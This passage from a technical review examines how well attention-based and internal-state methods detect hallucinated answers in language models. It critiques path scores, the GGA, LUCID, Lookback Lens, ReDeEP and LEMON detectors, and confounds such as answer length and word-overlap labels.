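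Li and colleagues report that on three-hop questions, the answers low on both scores were again the worst, even though hallucinated answers had the higher average path score. They describe the pattern of groups as consistent, but the worst group changed. It had low SAS each time, while its path score was low at one hop, high at two hops and low again at three. Answers with low path scores and high SAS did have the lowest error rate in the one-hop, two-hop, table and ComplexWebQuestions results.

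ComplexWebQuestions uses Freebase, a large general knowledge graph, and its questions need up to four hops. According to *Improving Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering by Learning Intermediate Supervision Signals*, 45% of the questions chain facts, 45% combine conditions that the answer must satisfy, and 10% ask for a comparison or an extreme, such as the largest or the earliest. Hallucinated answers again had higher path scores (p < 0.01). However, the path search covers only three steps, so it would find no path to an answer that is four steps away.

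Results for the Qwen3 models, released in 2025, were in the same direction. Li and colleagues report that hallucinated answers had higher path scores and lower SAS in both the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions (p < 0.001), and that errors were more common where SAS was low. They give no effect sizes for these models. In the one-hop test on Llama-2, a difference of about 0.006 had a similar p-value, so the Qwen3 results show that the direction holds but give little indication of whether the score is useful.

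The table questions add very little evidence. The model got about 85% of them wrong, and every group had an error rate between 81% and 88%. When the questions were split into equal halves by score, 85.0% of the high-scoring half and 84.2% of the low-scoring half were wrong. The averages do differ (t = −3.91), but a model that fails this often probably can't do the counting and comparing that many table questions require. Its attention to the answer cell would then have little to do with why it failed.

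### Why would attending to the evidence be a fault?

If the question is "Who directed *Jaws*?", the triple (Jaws, directed_by, Steven Spielberg) contains the whole answer. A model that puts all its attention on that triple is doing what a careful reader would do. Calling this a shortcut also reverses the word's meaning in the EUREQA experiment of Li, Zhou and colleagues, where a shortcut meant leaving the chain of facts.

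Li and colleagues reply that the path may suggest an answer but often lacks the information needed to verify it, and that the surrounding triples supply this context. On this view, a model that attends too heavily to the path has skipped the verification.

This is reasonable for comparisons, such as which of Spielberg's films came out first, because the path holds only one of the release years needed. But for most one-hop film questions, it is hard to see what the other triples could verify. Knowing that *Jaws* came out in 1975 and starred Roy Scheider does not help confirm that Spielberg directed it. A release year could distinguish two films with the same title, but only if the question said which one it meant.

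The reply also depends on the assumption that a model checks a fact by giving it a large attention weight, which may be wrong because a head compares its query with every key before it assigns any weights. Low attention to the triple about Roy Scheider could mean that the head compared it with the query and the match was poor.

In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT and two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, either the core reasoning path alone or the path plus increasing numbers of neighbouring facts. On questions from three collections based on the knowledge graph Wikidata, accuracy fell slightly as the number of neighbours grew. If models needed the surrounding facts to check an answer, they should have been less accurate with the path alone, so the result doesn't support that idea. However, the researchers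 chose the neighbours at random, and more relevant ones might have helped.

Dai and colleagues also interpret attention in the opposite way, treating attention to the facts that contain the answer as a sign of success. They found that models answered more questions correctly from plain triples than from ordinary prose. On one-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, for example, the smaller Vicuna model got 50.1% right with triples and 34.9% with the article text. They attribute the difference partly to attention, reporting that models picked out the information relevant to the answer more readily in triples. The study compared prompt formats, so it does not directly contradict the small gap between right and wrong answers in the path score study, but it shows how easily the same kind of attention can be taken as a sign of either success or failure.

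The strongest independent support for a link between concentration and error comes from *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), in which Guo, Lin and colleagues used a different measure. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three collections of questions that require several passages of text to answer. For each collection, they took 500 right and 500 wrong answers, as judged by another language model, and traced how much each token's internal state contributed to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, in which tokens are nodes and contributions are weighted links. They then computed each node's PageRank, a measure of centrality that takes into account how central the nodes linking to it are.

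In wrong answers, the most central node had a higher PageRank, so information flow depended more on a single hub. The longest chains of contributions were also shorter. Qwen3-8B showed similar differences. These differences fit the idea that a model can fail by drawing on too little of its input, particularly when it has to combine several passages.

The hub could be anything, including a misleading passage, so this does not show that attending to the correct path is harmful. In a further test, Guo and colleagues mixed supporting passages with distracting ones. They report that in wrong answers the retrieved text dominated and the question had too little lasting influence. A model that focuses on a passage merely because it shares words with the question has concentrated on the wrong evidence. This would still produce a favorable path score, because the distracting passage lies off the path.

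### Other explanations for the gap

The number of correct answers may matter more than anything the model does. Long lists of answers tend to raise the path score by lengthening the path, and questions with such lists may also be harder. Suppose a test contains 1,000 questions about directors and 1,000 about casts:

| Question type | Average path score | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Director, usually one name | 0.70 | 50 of 1,000 |
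| Cast, usually several names | 0.80 | 300 of 1,000 |

Within each question type, right and wrong answers have the same average score. When the types are combined, however, hallucinated answers average 0.79 and truthful ones 0.74, because most hallucinated answers come from the questions about casts, which have higher scores. The gap of about 0.04 in this invented example is several times larger than the one estimated for the real one-hop test, even though the score can't show whether any particular director or cast answer is right.

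Two-hop questions make this problem worse because a question asking for all the films by the director of *Jaws* can easily bring in a dozen path triples. Mistaken reference answers could add to it. If the graph merges three films called *Jane Eyre*, a question about an actor's co-stars gains extra "correct" answers, each with its own path. The extra answers raise the path score and make it harder for a truthful reply to match the full list.

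A related problem is that some answers to three-hop questions can also be reached by a shorter path. *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) found that a system restricted to facts one hop from the question's entity did surprisingly well on three-hop questions. One example asks for the directors of films written by the writer of *Blue Collar*. Paul Schrader co-wrote and directed *Blue Collar*, so he is both the writer in the middle of the chain and one of the answers. The shortest path to him is a single link from the film, which could be its directing credit.

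The word "shortcut" fits here, because a model could retrieve the film's director without using its writer. But the answer would be correct, and the short path would tend to give it a low score. If many three-hop questions are like this, easy questions with short paths would lower the average score for truthful answers, and harder questions with longer paths would raise the average for hallucinated ones. That would produce a gap in the observed direction.

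Even a real shortcut on a longer chain might not show in the path score, because the score adds up the attention on all the path triples. In the example about the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*, one model might divide its attention evenly between the directing credit and Spielberg's birthplace, while another might put it all on the directing credit and guess the birthplace. If the totals were equal, both models would have the same path score, although only the second skipped a step. Reporting the attention on each triple separately would reveal the difference.

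Copying a wrong name from a neighbouring triple should have the opposite effect and lower the path score. If a model says that Roy Scheider directed *Jaws*, it has probably attended to the triple about the cast, which is off the path. This kind of mistake probably doesn't explain why low path scores went with so much error in the one-hop test. SAS also compares the answer with neighbouring triples, so a copied name could still get a high SAS. If the mistake were common, the group with low path scores and high SAS should contain many errors, but it had the fewest, at 5.0%.

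The errors among answers low on both scores may have other causes. The model may have recalled a name that appears in none of the triples, or it may have added an explanation despite the instruction to give only names. Extra words can lower both scores, because they draw attention away from the path and resemble no triple, and can also lower the F1 used to label the answer. Reading a sample of the wrong answers in this group would show which of these happened. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same type of question, with equally long paths, would remove the effect of long answer lists.

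## Turning the path score into a hallucination detector

To find out whether the path score can identify individual wrong answers, Li and colleagues built a detector called Graph Grounding and Alignment (GGA) in 2025. It combines the path score, SAS and some simple features of the answer's text. On one-hop film questions, it reaches an AUC of 0.834 for answers from Llama-2-7B-chat and 0.853 for answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The path score contributes little to these results. On its own, it is barely better than guessing, and without the text features, GGA loses about half of its advantage over guessing.

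### The semantic alignment score

To compute SAS, a program first collects the path triples and some of their neighbours. It keeps a neighbour only if its relation is on a list of informative ones, such as directed_by or genre. It then runs each triple through the language model as a short piece of text and averages the token vectors into a single vector, g_i. With h_t as the model's vector for answer token t, the score is

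SAS = 1/T × Σ_t max_i cos(h_t, g_i)

where T is the number of answer tokens and cos(h, g) is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

Suppose the answer "Steven Spielberg" has two tokens and is compared with two triples. "Steven" has a similarity of 0.50 with the directing credit and 0.30 with the release year, while "Spielberg" has 0.40 and 0.35. The program keeps the higher value for each token, so SAS is (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45.

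Li and colleagues interpret a low SAS as a sign that the feed-forward networks have drifted from the supplied facts towards what the model learnt in training. SAS can't establish this, because a token's vector is a running sum of the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward networks, and either could cause a poor match. The vector at "Spielberg" is also used to predict the next token, so it may carry more information about what follows the name than about the name itself.

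### Text features and the classifier

GGA adds six "surface cues", none of which uses the facts or the model's internals:

- the length of the output
- how much of it is repetition
- the average word length
- the proportion of unique words
- whether the prefix "ans:" is present
- the number of commas and question marks

All the features go into XGBoost, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might split first on whether SAS is below 0.35 and then on whether the path score is above 0.74. Such splits suit the one-hop results, in which a high path score went with more error when SAS was high and less error when SAS was low. A formula that only added the two scores could not represent that reversal.

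Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 37,500 questions from MetaQA's one-hop training set, using 80% to fit the trees and 20% for validation. They say the evaluation covered the full test set of 9,947 questions.

Some surface cues may predict the hallucination label because of how the experiment scores answers. Extra words lower an answer's F1, so a long reply can fail the comparison even if it gives the right name. For a two-word reference answer such as "Steven Spielberg", a 12-word reply containing the full name has an F1 of 2 × 2/(12 + 2) ≈ 0.29, just below the 0.3 needed to pass. The labelling program strips some stock phrases first, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it. A classifier given the reply's length could then predict the label without detecting any false statement.

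### What each feature contributes

Li and colleagues also trained the classifier on smaller sets of features. Recall is the proportion of hallucinated answers that the detector flags.

| Features | Llama-2 AUC | Llama-2 recall | Qwen2.5 AUC | Qwen2.5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path score | 0.5502 | 0.4763 | 0.5067 | 0.6770 |
| SAS | 0.6324 | 0.7291 | 0.6331 | 0.6527 |
| Path score and SAS | 0.6574 | 0.7374 | 0.6730 | 0.5170 |
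| Path score, SAS and surface cues | 0.8328 | 0.5223 | 0.8506 | 0.5300 |

Adding the path score to SAS raises the AUC by 0.025 for Llama-2 and 0.040 for Qwen2.5. Adding the surface cues raises it by a further 0.175 and 0.178.

Li and colleagues don't report results for a classifier trained on the surface cues alone, in either the main text or the appendices. If the surface cues alone reached 0.82 for Llama-2, the two internal scores would add only about 0.01. If they reached 0.70, the internal scores would add 0.13, and GGA would be decent evidence that the model's internals contain information that its text does not. The paper concludes that GGA outperforms surface-based methods, among others, but none of the six baselines in its comparison is surface-based.

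### The same results with different features

Li and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that uses only the path score (SSR) and SAS, and they don't mention surface cues. Yet its main results match GGA's in every published digit, including the AUCs of 0.8341 and 0.8528.

The paper's own breakdown by feature has the same problem. It lists AUCs of 0.8328 and 0.8506 and recalls of 0.5223 and 0.5300 for "SSR + SAS", but in 2025 those four numbers were reported for the detector that also used surface cues. The 2025 results for the two internal scores without surface cues, 0.6574 and 0.6730, no longer appear. The results for each score on its own are unchanged.

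The two descriptions can't both be right, and the 2025 one is much more plausible. If the path score and SAS were independent and roughly bell-shaped, combining a signal with an AUC of 0.550 and one with an AUC of 0.632 would give an AUC of about 0.64. Decision trees can do somewhat better by using interactions between the scores, and the one-hop results suggest how much. Ranking answers only by which of the four groups they fell into, from the group with a 22.2% error rate down to the one with 5.0%, gives an AUC of about 0.66. That is almost exactly the 2025 figure for the two scores together, and far below 0.83.

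The simplest explanation is that the 2026 paper reused the full detector's results and left the surface cues out of the description. The list of features in the paper's public code should show whether this is right. Until someone checks it, 0.83 and 0.85 are best treated as results for a detector that includes surface cues. The 2026 paper also cites the increase to 0.83 as evidence that the path score and SAS complement each other. The 2025 figures support this, but the gain is only 0.025 to 0.040.

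### The comparison with other detectors

Three of the six baselines use the model's confidence. Perplexity measures how improbable the output is under the model, token confidence averages the highest probability at each step, and maximum token probability takes the highest value in the answer. The other three compare two texts. BERTScore measures the similarity of their word vectors, embedding divergence measures the distance between vectors for the whole texts, and a natural language inference (NLI) model estimates the chance that one text contradicts the other.

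According to the main text of the 2025 paper, the text-comparison methods compare the model's answer with the correct answer, but according to its appendix, they compare it with the question. If the appendix is right, the NLI baseline had little chance of working, because "Who directed *Jaws*?" makes no claim for an answer to contradict. The program also caps the maximum-probability baseline's values at 0.95. A short answer will often contain at least one token with a probability above that, so many answers would tie. This baseline's AUC for Llama-2 is exactly 0.5000, the same as chance.

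The strongest baseline for Llama-2 was embedding divergence. Its AUC of 0.691 was higher than the 0.657 for the path score and SAS together, even though, according to the appendix, it has access to neither the facts nor the correct answer. For Qwen2.5, the two internal scores together reached 0.673, while no baseline exceeded 0.504.

The baselines also seem to have been tested on different answers from GGA. Precision is the proportion of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and only certain whole-number counts of answers reproduce the published precision, recall and F1 scores. For embedding divergence on Llama-2, the scores fit 1,500 answers, of which 193 (12.9%) were hallucinated. The perplexity scores fit only 200 answers. GGA's scores imply a hallucination rate of about 7.2%, and a gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance between samples from the same test. A stricter labelling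 rule for the baselines could explain the gap. The paper's earlier analysis counts answers with an F1 of 0.3 as correct, but its description of the detector includes only exact match.

For Qwen2.5, the hallucination rates agree at about 6%, but the baseline scores are consistent with a sample of only 500 answers, 31 of them hallucinations. Embedding divergence flagged 498 of the 500. With so few hallucinations, an AUC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.1. That margin is too small to explain GGA's lead on Qwen2.5, but the published comparison is too imprecise to rank the baselines.

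### How many answers the detector gets right

For Llama-2, GGA has a precision of 0.563 and a recall of 0.517. Converting these to numbers of answers requires the base rate, the proportion of answers that are hallucinated. Two baselines that did no better than guessing had a precision of 0.132, which suggests a base rate of about 13%, since the precision of random guessing is about equal to the base rate. GGA's own scores imply a base rate of 7.2%, which is probably the better figure for its test.

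| In 1,000 answers | Base rate 13.2% | Base rate 7.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 132 | 72 |
| Flagged | 121 | 66 |
| Flagged correctly | 68 | 37 |
| Flagged wrongly | 53 | 29 |
| Missed | 64 | 35 |

With either base rate, more than four in ten flags are false alarms, and nearly half of the hallucinations go unflagged. The detector could still be useful for filtering answers. At the lower base rate, a user who discarded every flagged answer would lose 29 correct ones, and the error rate would fall from 7.2% among all answers to 3.7% among those kept. But a flag would be a poor basis for telling someone that a particular answer is false.

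### Answer length as a rival detector

Answer length alone can work surprisingly well as a detector. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to three collections of general questions. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. Longer answers were more often wrong. The length of a single answer had an average AUC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. Averaging the lengths of several answers to the same question raised this to 0.721 and 0.713. Semantic entropy, a well-known method that samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, scored 0.773 and 0.732.

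Some elaborate detectors may largely be measuring length. EigenScore analyses the model's internal vectors across several answers, and its scores correlated with length at 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral. Its AUC was 0.747 for Llama and 0.694 for Mistral, which for Mistral was no better than using length alone.

Word-overlap labels make this worse. The study also labelled answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, and counted anything below 0.3 as hallucinated. Li and colleagues use the same cut-off with a similar measure. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, whether or not they were true. In one test on Mistral, perplexity had an AUC of 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the language model's judgments. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers raised a detector's AUC on the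 same questions from 0.852 to 0.964, though the repetition added no new claims.

Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed that only 40% of the answers the overlap rule had marked as hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74% of those marked by the language-model judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the overlap rule would probably do better on a random sample. It should also make fewer mistakes on short answers in a fixed format, like those to the film questions.

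Length isn't always informative, either. *HalluCXR* (2026) studied models that answer questions about chest X-rays and found that a classifier using only length had an AUC of 0.843. Adding confidence and question type raised the AUC to only 0.858. But for targeted questions with uniformly short answers, length had an AUC of 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. Film answers are short too, so length alone may not account for GGA's jump from 0.66 to 0.83. The comma count and the "ans:" flag could still reveal long lists and badly formatted replies.

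A practical detector should use surface cues that help predict false answers, such as length if long answers are more often false. But it is a mistake to attribute the detector's performance to attention, or to expect it to carry over to a model or prompt that produces answers of a different length.

### Keeping the attention on each fact separate

The path score adds up attention across all the path triples, layers and heads. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, took the opposite approach. Their detector, LUCID, keeps a separate value for every entity and relation in the retrieved facts, at every head in every layer. For entity *e*, layer *l* and head *h*, the value is

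α_{e,l,h} = 1/(|T_e| · |A|) × Σ_a Σ_t α_{a,t,l,h}

where T_e is the set of tokens for that entity and A is the set of response tokens. This is the average attention weight from a response token to one of the entity's tokens. Dividing by the number of entity tokens prevents long names from scoring higher just because of their length, which is a problem for the path score. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers of 28 heads, each entity gets a list of 784 numbers. Each relation gets a similar list, plus a score for how closely its name matches the question.

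LUCID then rebuilds the retrieved triples as a graph and passes these lists to a graph neural network, a model that combines each entity's numbers with those of its neighbours. After two rounds of combining, each entity's numbers reflect facts up to two links away. The network adds up the results for all the entities and outputs a probability that the response contains a hallucination. It doesn't need the shortest path or the correct answer, so it can run on questions with unknown answers.

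One response in the study shows the kind of error LUCID is meant to catch. The task was to name a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc, and the retrieved facts identified MarketMakers as one. The model answered Dealmakers Expo instead, with the explanation that it sounded like a business event.

Zhu and colleagues had two people label each response independently, and a third settled disagreements. A response counted as hallucinated if at least one of its factual statements contradicted the retrieved facts or established knowledge, or was supported by neither. On average, 29.65% of responses were hallucinated.

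LUCID was trained on responses to ComplexWebQuestions and tested on three other collections, each with three systems for retrieving facts. Its AUC ranged from 0.721 to 0.812. It had the highest AUC in six of the nine combinations, and one of the 15 baselines did slightly better in the other three. These AUCs are lower than GGA's, but GGA's training and test questions came from the same film collection and its labels came from word matching. LUCID's results are more convincing evidence than GGA's that a detector can work on unfamiliar questions.

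To find out whether attention mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced the attention values with random numbers and kept the rest of the detector. Performance fell substantially, though they show the result only in a chart that averages accuracy, AUC and correlation. Features from the model's internal vectors did little better than random numbers in their tests, whereas Li and colleagues found that SAS, which uses such vectors, beat attention. Averaging may explain the difference, because the weaker signal in each study had been averaged more. Li and colleagues reduced attention to a single number, while Zhu and colleagues kept hundreds of attention values but averaged the vector-based features across layers.

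The random-number test shows that the attention values contain useful information, but that information could include length. The average weight on an entity tends to fall as the text gets longer, because each head's weights add up to a fixed total. A longer response also has more chances to include an unsupported statement, and one is enough for the response to count as hallucinated here. The 15 baselines do not include GGA or a detector that uses length alone.

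LUCID does have a demonstrated use in choosing which questions to send to a larger model. On GrailQA, with one retrieval system, Qwen2.5-7B answered 69.2% of questions correctly and the larger Qwen3-235B answered 77.0%. When Zhu and colleagues sent the larger model only the questions whose answers had a high predicted risk, accuracy was 76.3% at about 35% of the larger model's cost. If cost is proportional to the number of questions sent, choosing the same number at random would have given about 72%. Sending the questions with the longest answers would be a tougher comparison than random choice.

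### A checklist for a fair test

- Train the same classifier on surface cues alone, then add the attention score and report the change in AUC. It also helps to compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector called the Latent Critic and found AUCs between 0.955 and 0.980 in four length bands. In the longest tenth of answers, the AUC was 0.865, based on only 31 answers.
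- Run every detector on the same answers with the same labels, and give none of them a feature that depends on the correct answer unless all of them have it.
- Test on collections of questions that played no part in training, preferably with a different model and prompt. In a single collection, a classifier can learn which types of question the model usually gets wrong.
- Have people label at least a random sample of the answers, and report how often they agree. If another program labels the rest, check its labels against theirs.
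- Report the base rate, and work out the precision for the rate expected in use. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that one model's hallucination rate fell from 83.6% to 12.3% when the prompt asked for answers of a set length. If GGA kept its recall of 51.7% and wrongly flagged 3.1% of sound answers, as the lower base rate implies, its precision would be about 88% where 30% of answers were hallucinated and 14% where only 1% were.

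## Comparing attention to the supplied text with attention to the model's own output

Most prompts contain no marked reasoning path, but it is always possible to separate the prompt's tokens from those the model generated. Several detectors compare the model's attention to each. They treat too little attention to the supplied text as the warning sign, whereas Li and colleagues look for too much attention to one part of it.

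### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model inventing a detail attends less to its source and more to its own recent words. Suppose the prompt has N tokens and the model is about to write its t-th token. For each head, their program computes two averages and a ratio:

A(context) = 1/N × (sum of the weights on the prompt tokens)

A(new) = 1/(t − 1) × (sum of the weights on the tokens written so far)

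lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A high ratio means more attention to the supplied text. If a program puts attention to the generated tokens in the numerator instead, each ratio *r* becomes 1 − *r*, so anyone comparing results needs to check which numerator each program uses.

As an invented example, take a model with two heads that is summarizing a 200-token article about *Jaws* and has written 10 tokens.

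| Head | Mass on article | Mass on new tokens | A(context) | A(new) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 0.0040 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0040 | 0.0200 | 0.167 |

The ratios then go into a logistic regression, which multiplies each by a learned coefficient, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability that the text is sound. With coefficients of 4 and −3 and a constant of −1, the total is 4 × 0.545 − 3 × 0.167 − 1 ≈ 0.68, which gives a probability of 0.66. To judge a phrase, the program first averages each head's ratio over the phrase's tokens. Llama-2-7B-chat has 1,024 heads, so each phrase has 1,024 averages.

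Because the ratio uses per-token averages, evenly spread attention gives 0.5 for a prompt of any length. When attention is uneven, as it usually is, the ratio also depends on how much the model has already written. If head 2 still put 0.80 on the article and 0.20 on its own output after 100 tokens, A(new) would fall to 0.002 and the ratio would rise from 0.17 to 0.67. A classifier's predictions could therefore reflect where in a response errors tend to occur. The ratio also counts weight on an attention sink at the start of the prompt as attention to the context.

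Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions. Each question came with three documents, and the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o marked the phrases that the supplied text didn't support. People who checked samples of its judgments agreed with 97% of them for summaries and 94% for answers, though they could see GPT-4o's verdict while checking.

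One test gave the classifier phrases whose boundaries GPT-4o had marked. The other gave it every run of eight tokens and counted a run as hallucinated if it overlapped an unsupported phrase. The table compares the classifier's AUCs with those of a classifier that uses the model's internal vectors at layer 28.

| Detector and training task | Marked phrases, same task | Marked phrases, other task | Eight-token runs, same task | Eight-token runs, other task |
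|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback Lens, summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Internal vectors, questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Internal vectors, summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

In ordinary use, the beginning and end of a false phrase aren't marked in advance, so 0.66 is a better guide to performance on an unfamiliar task than 0.85. The same-task results for eight-token runs look too good, because runs should be harder to classify than marked phrases, yet the classifier using internal vectors did better on them, possibly because neighbouring runs share most of their tokens. If runs from one response fell into both the training and test halves, a classifier could do well by recognizing the response.

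The classifier gave some heads negative coefficients, so a lower ratio in those heads, meaning relatively less attention to the context, counted as evidence against hallucination. A detector trained on questions using only the 100 heads with the most negative coefficients reached an AUC of 0.744 on marked phrases in summaries, almost the same as the 0.754 for the 100 most positive. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads keep the output consistent with itself. Coefficients are an imperfect guide to what a head does, because a regression can give a head a negative coefficient just to correct for other heads that behave similarly. Still, averaging the ratio over all heads could cancel out much of the signal.

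They also used the detector to steer the model. At each step, the model sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each, and the program kept the one that Lookback Lens scored as most likely to be sound. On XSum, a different set of news summaries, the share that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Steering with the internal-vector classifiers gave between 47.5% and 48.9%, so sampling several continuations doesn't explain the gain by itself. But GPT-4o also supplied the detector's training labels, so some of the gain could reflect the particular way GPT-4o judges summaries.

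### ReDeEP

A model can attend to the right passage and still write something else. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) therefore measured both how closely the answer matches the text that each head attends to and how much the feed-forward networks change the model's next-word predictions. They used RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and business descriptions in which people had marked statements that the supplied text contradicted or did not support.

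To compute the external context score, the program takes the 10% of context tokens to which a head gives the most weight, averages their last-layer vectors, and measures the cosine similarity between that average and the last-layer vector of the current answer token. Because attention only selects the tokens, a head with 1% of its weight on the context gets the same score as one with 90% if their top tokens are the same. The score is therefore closer to the semantic alignment score of Li and colleagues than to an attention mass.

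The parametric knowledge score uses the "logit lens", which applies the model's final prediction step to a vector from an earlier layer to convert it into word probabilities. The program does this before and after a feed-forward network and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Sun and colleagues interpret a large change as knowledge added from training. But a feed-forward network could also change the prediction by processing what the attention heads had just copied from the prompt.

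In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The results aren't independent across heads, because every head's score uses the same answer vector. The context score's link with hallucination tended to be stronger in copying heads, whose outputs make the attended word more likely to appear next, but the correlation was moderate (0.46).

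The detector adds up the parametric scores of selected layers and subtracts the weighted context scores of selected heads. The table shows the AUCs on RAGTruth for the version that scores each token.

| Model | Context score only | Parametric score only | Both | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.723 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 | 0.721 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
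| Llama-3-8B | 0.734 | 0.610 | 0.752 | 0.709 |

Most of the performance comes from the context score, and for the two Llama-2 models the lead over the best rival is 0.01 or less. A version that compares whole passages does slightly better on both but needs a separate model to measure their similarity. The published results list the same figures for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B for four rival detectors, which is almost certainly a copying error. None of those four had the best score for either model.

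To test whether the selected parts of the model mattered, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses much more than the same changes to similar heads and layers did. This shows that the model relies on these parts working normally when it writes a true response, but not that they had failed when it hallucinated.

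In a separate check on those responses, the researchers took the passage with the highest average attention for each hallucinated phrase and asked GPT-4o whether it contained the information that the phrase conflicted with. It did in 77.5% of cases, and the researchers conclude that the model usually found the right information but lost it in later processing. They don't give the corresponding figure for truthful phrases or for a randomly chosen passage, so it's unclear how unusual 77.5% is. Even so, a detector that looked only for missing attention would have little evidence to use in most of these cases.

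Their method for correcting errors, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), acts when a token's hallucination score passes a threshold. On RAGTruth, it multiplies the outputs of selected copying heads by 5 and those of selected feed-forward networks by 0.2. The adjusted heads' attention weights stay the same while their outputs count five times as much, so weights alone can't show how strongly a passage affects the answer. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare answers with and without the change, and report a modest improvement in truthfulness. They didn't measure whether the answers became less complete or less fluent.

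### Topological divergence

TOHA, the method in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025), treats tokens as nodes in a graph and attention weights as the links between them. It uses the overall pattern of links between the prompt and the response. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), TOHA computes how much the structure of the response differs from that of the prompt, and treats a larger difference as a stronger sign of hallucination.

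TOHA computes this divergence separately for each head. It uses two small sets of labelled answers, one hallucinated and one sound, to find the heads that best distinguish between them, then averages the divergence over those heads to get the final score. This takes fewer labels than training a classifier on every head, but the heads are chosen for one model, so a new model needs its own labelled answers.

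### Moving a detector to a new model

The tests of Lookback Lens and ReDeEP used models from 2023 and 2024, which newer models have since overtaken. A detector tied to one model's heads has to be rebuilt for each new model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows why by comparing lookback ratios head by head in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Given the record of a restaurant that closes on Mondays, both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. The correlation between their lookback ratios at the false word "Sunday" was 0.04. Across 104 hallucinated words that the two models shared, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

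Head numbers are arbitrary, which explains much of this. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their parts of the output matrix, does not change what the layer computes, so there is no reason to expect head 13 in one model to do the same job as head 13 in another.

Chuang and colleagues applied a detector trained on Llama-2-7B to the 13B model. To do this, they ran the 13B model on text written by the 7B model and fitted a formula that predicted the smaller model's attention ratios from the larger one's. When the task changed as well, the transferred detector had AUCs of 0.735 and 0.782 on marked phrases, compared with about 0.84 for one trained on the 13B model itself. The transfer was probably easier because the two models belong to the same family.

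LEMON is a graph neural network whose output doesn't depend on how the attention heads within a layer are numbered. It merges the prompt into a single node, averages the response over windows of eight tokens and discards individual attention weights below 0.1. It also uses the probability that the language model gave to each token it wrote. The researchers trained LEMON on five language models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been held out once. The AUCs below are averages over the three RAGTruth tasks, and those for LEMON are from its better version.

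| Method | Mean AUC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens with heads matched between models | 0.571 |
| Token probability, without training | 0.598 |
| Network trained on token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Lookback Lens was barely better than guessing. LEMON scores about 0.10 higher than token probability used without training, but a network trained on the same probabilities closes half of that gap. Attention adds the other 0.05 or so, which is useful but leaves LEMON a fairly weak detector.

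The labels add further uncertainty. People had labelled the responses of only three of the six models, and Qwen2.5-32B labelled the rest. Bar-Shalom and colleagues audited 90 of the responses Qwen labelled and found that it often flagged statements that the source supported, especially in answers to questions and in business descriptions.

They also tested LEMON on ten other models answering questions without supplied documents, using between 53 and 100 answers per model. Its mean AUC was about 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probability. This is encouraging for detection, but because the models had no source text, LEMON must be detecting something besides low attention to the context, such as general uncertainty.

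On Llama-2-13B, monitoring added only 6% to 8% to the time needed to generate each token, including the time added by switching to the slower attention program. Like the path score, though, the method can't monitor a closed model.

### Reading the answer through a second model

One way around that limit is to give the finished answer to a separate open model and analyze that model's internals. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested seven such models, from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each model processed the source, the question and the answer in one pass. A classifier then used 18 kinds of feature, including each head's attention from the answer to the source and each head's attention entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated on a few tokens.

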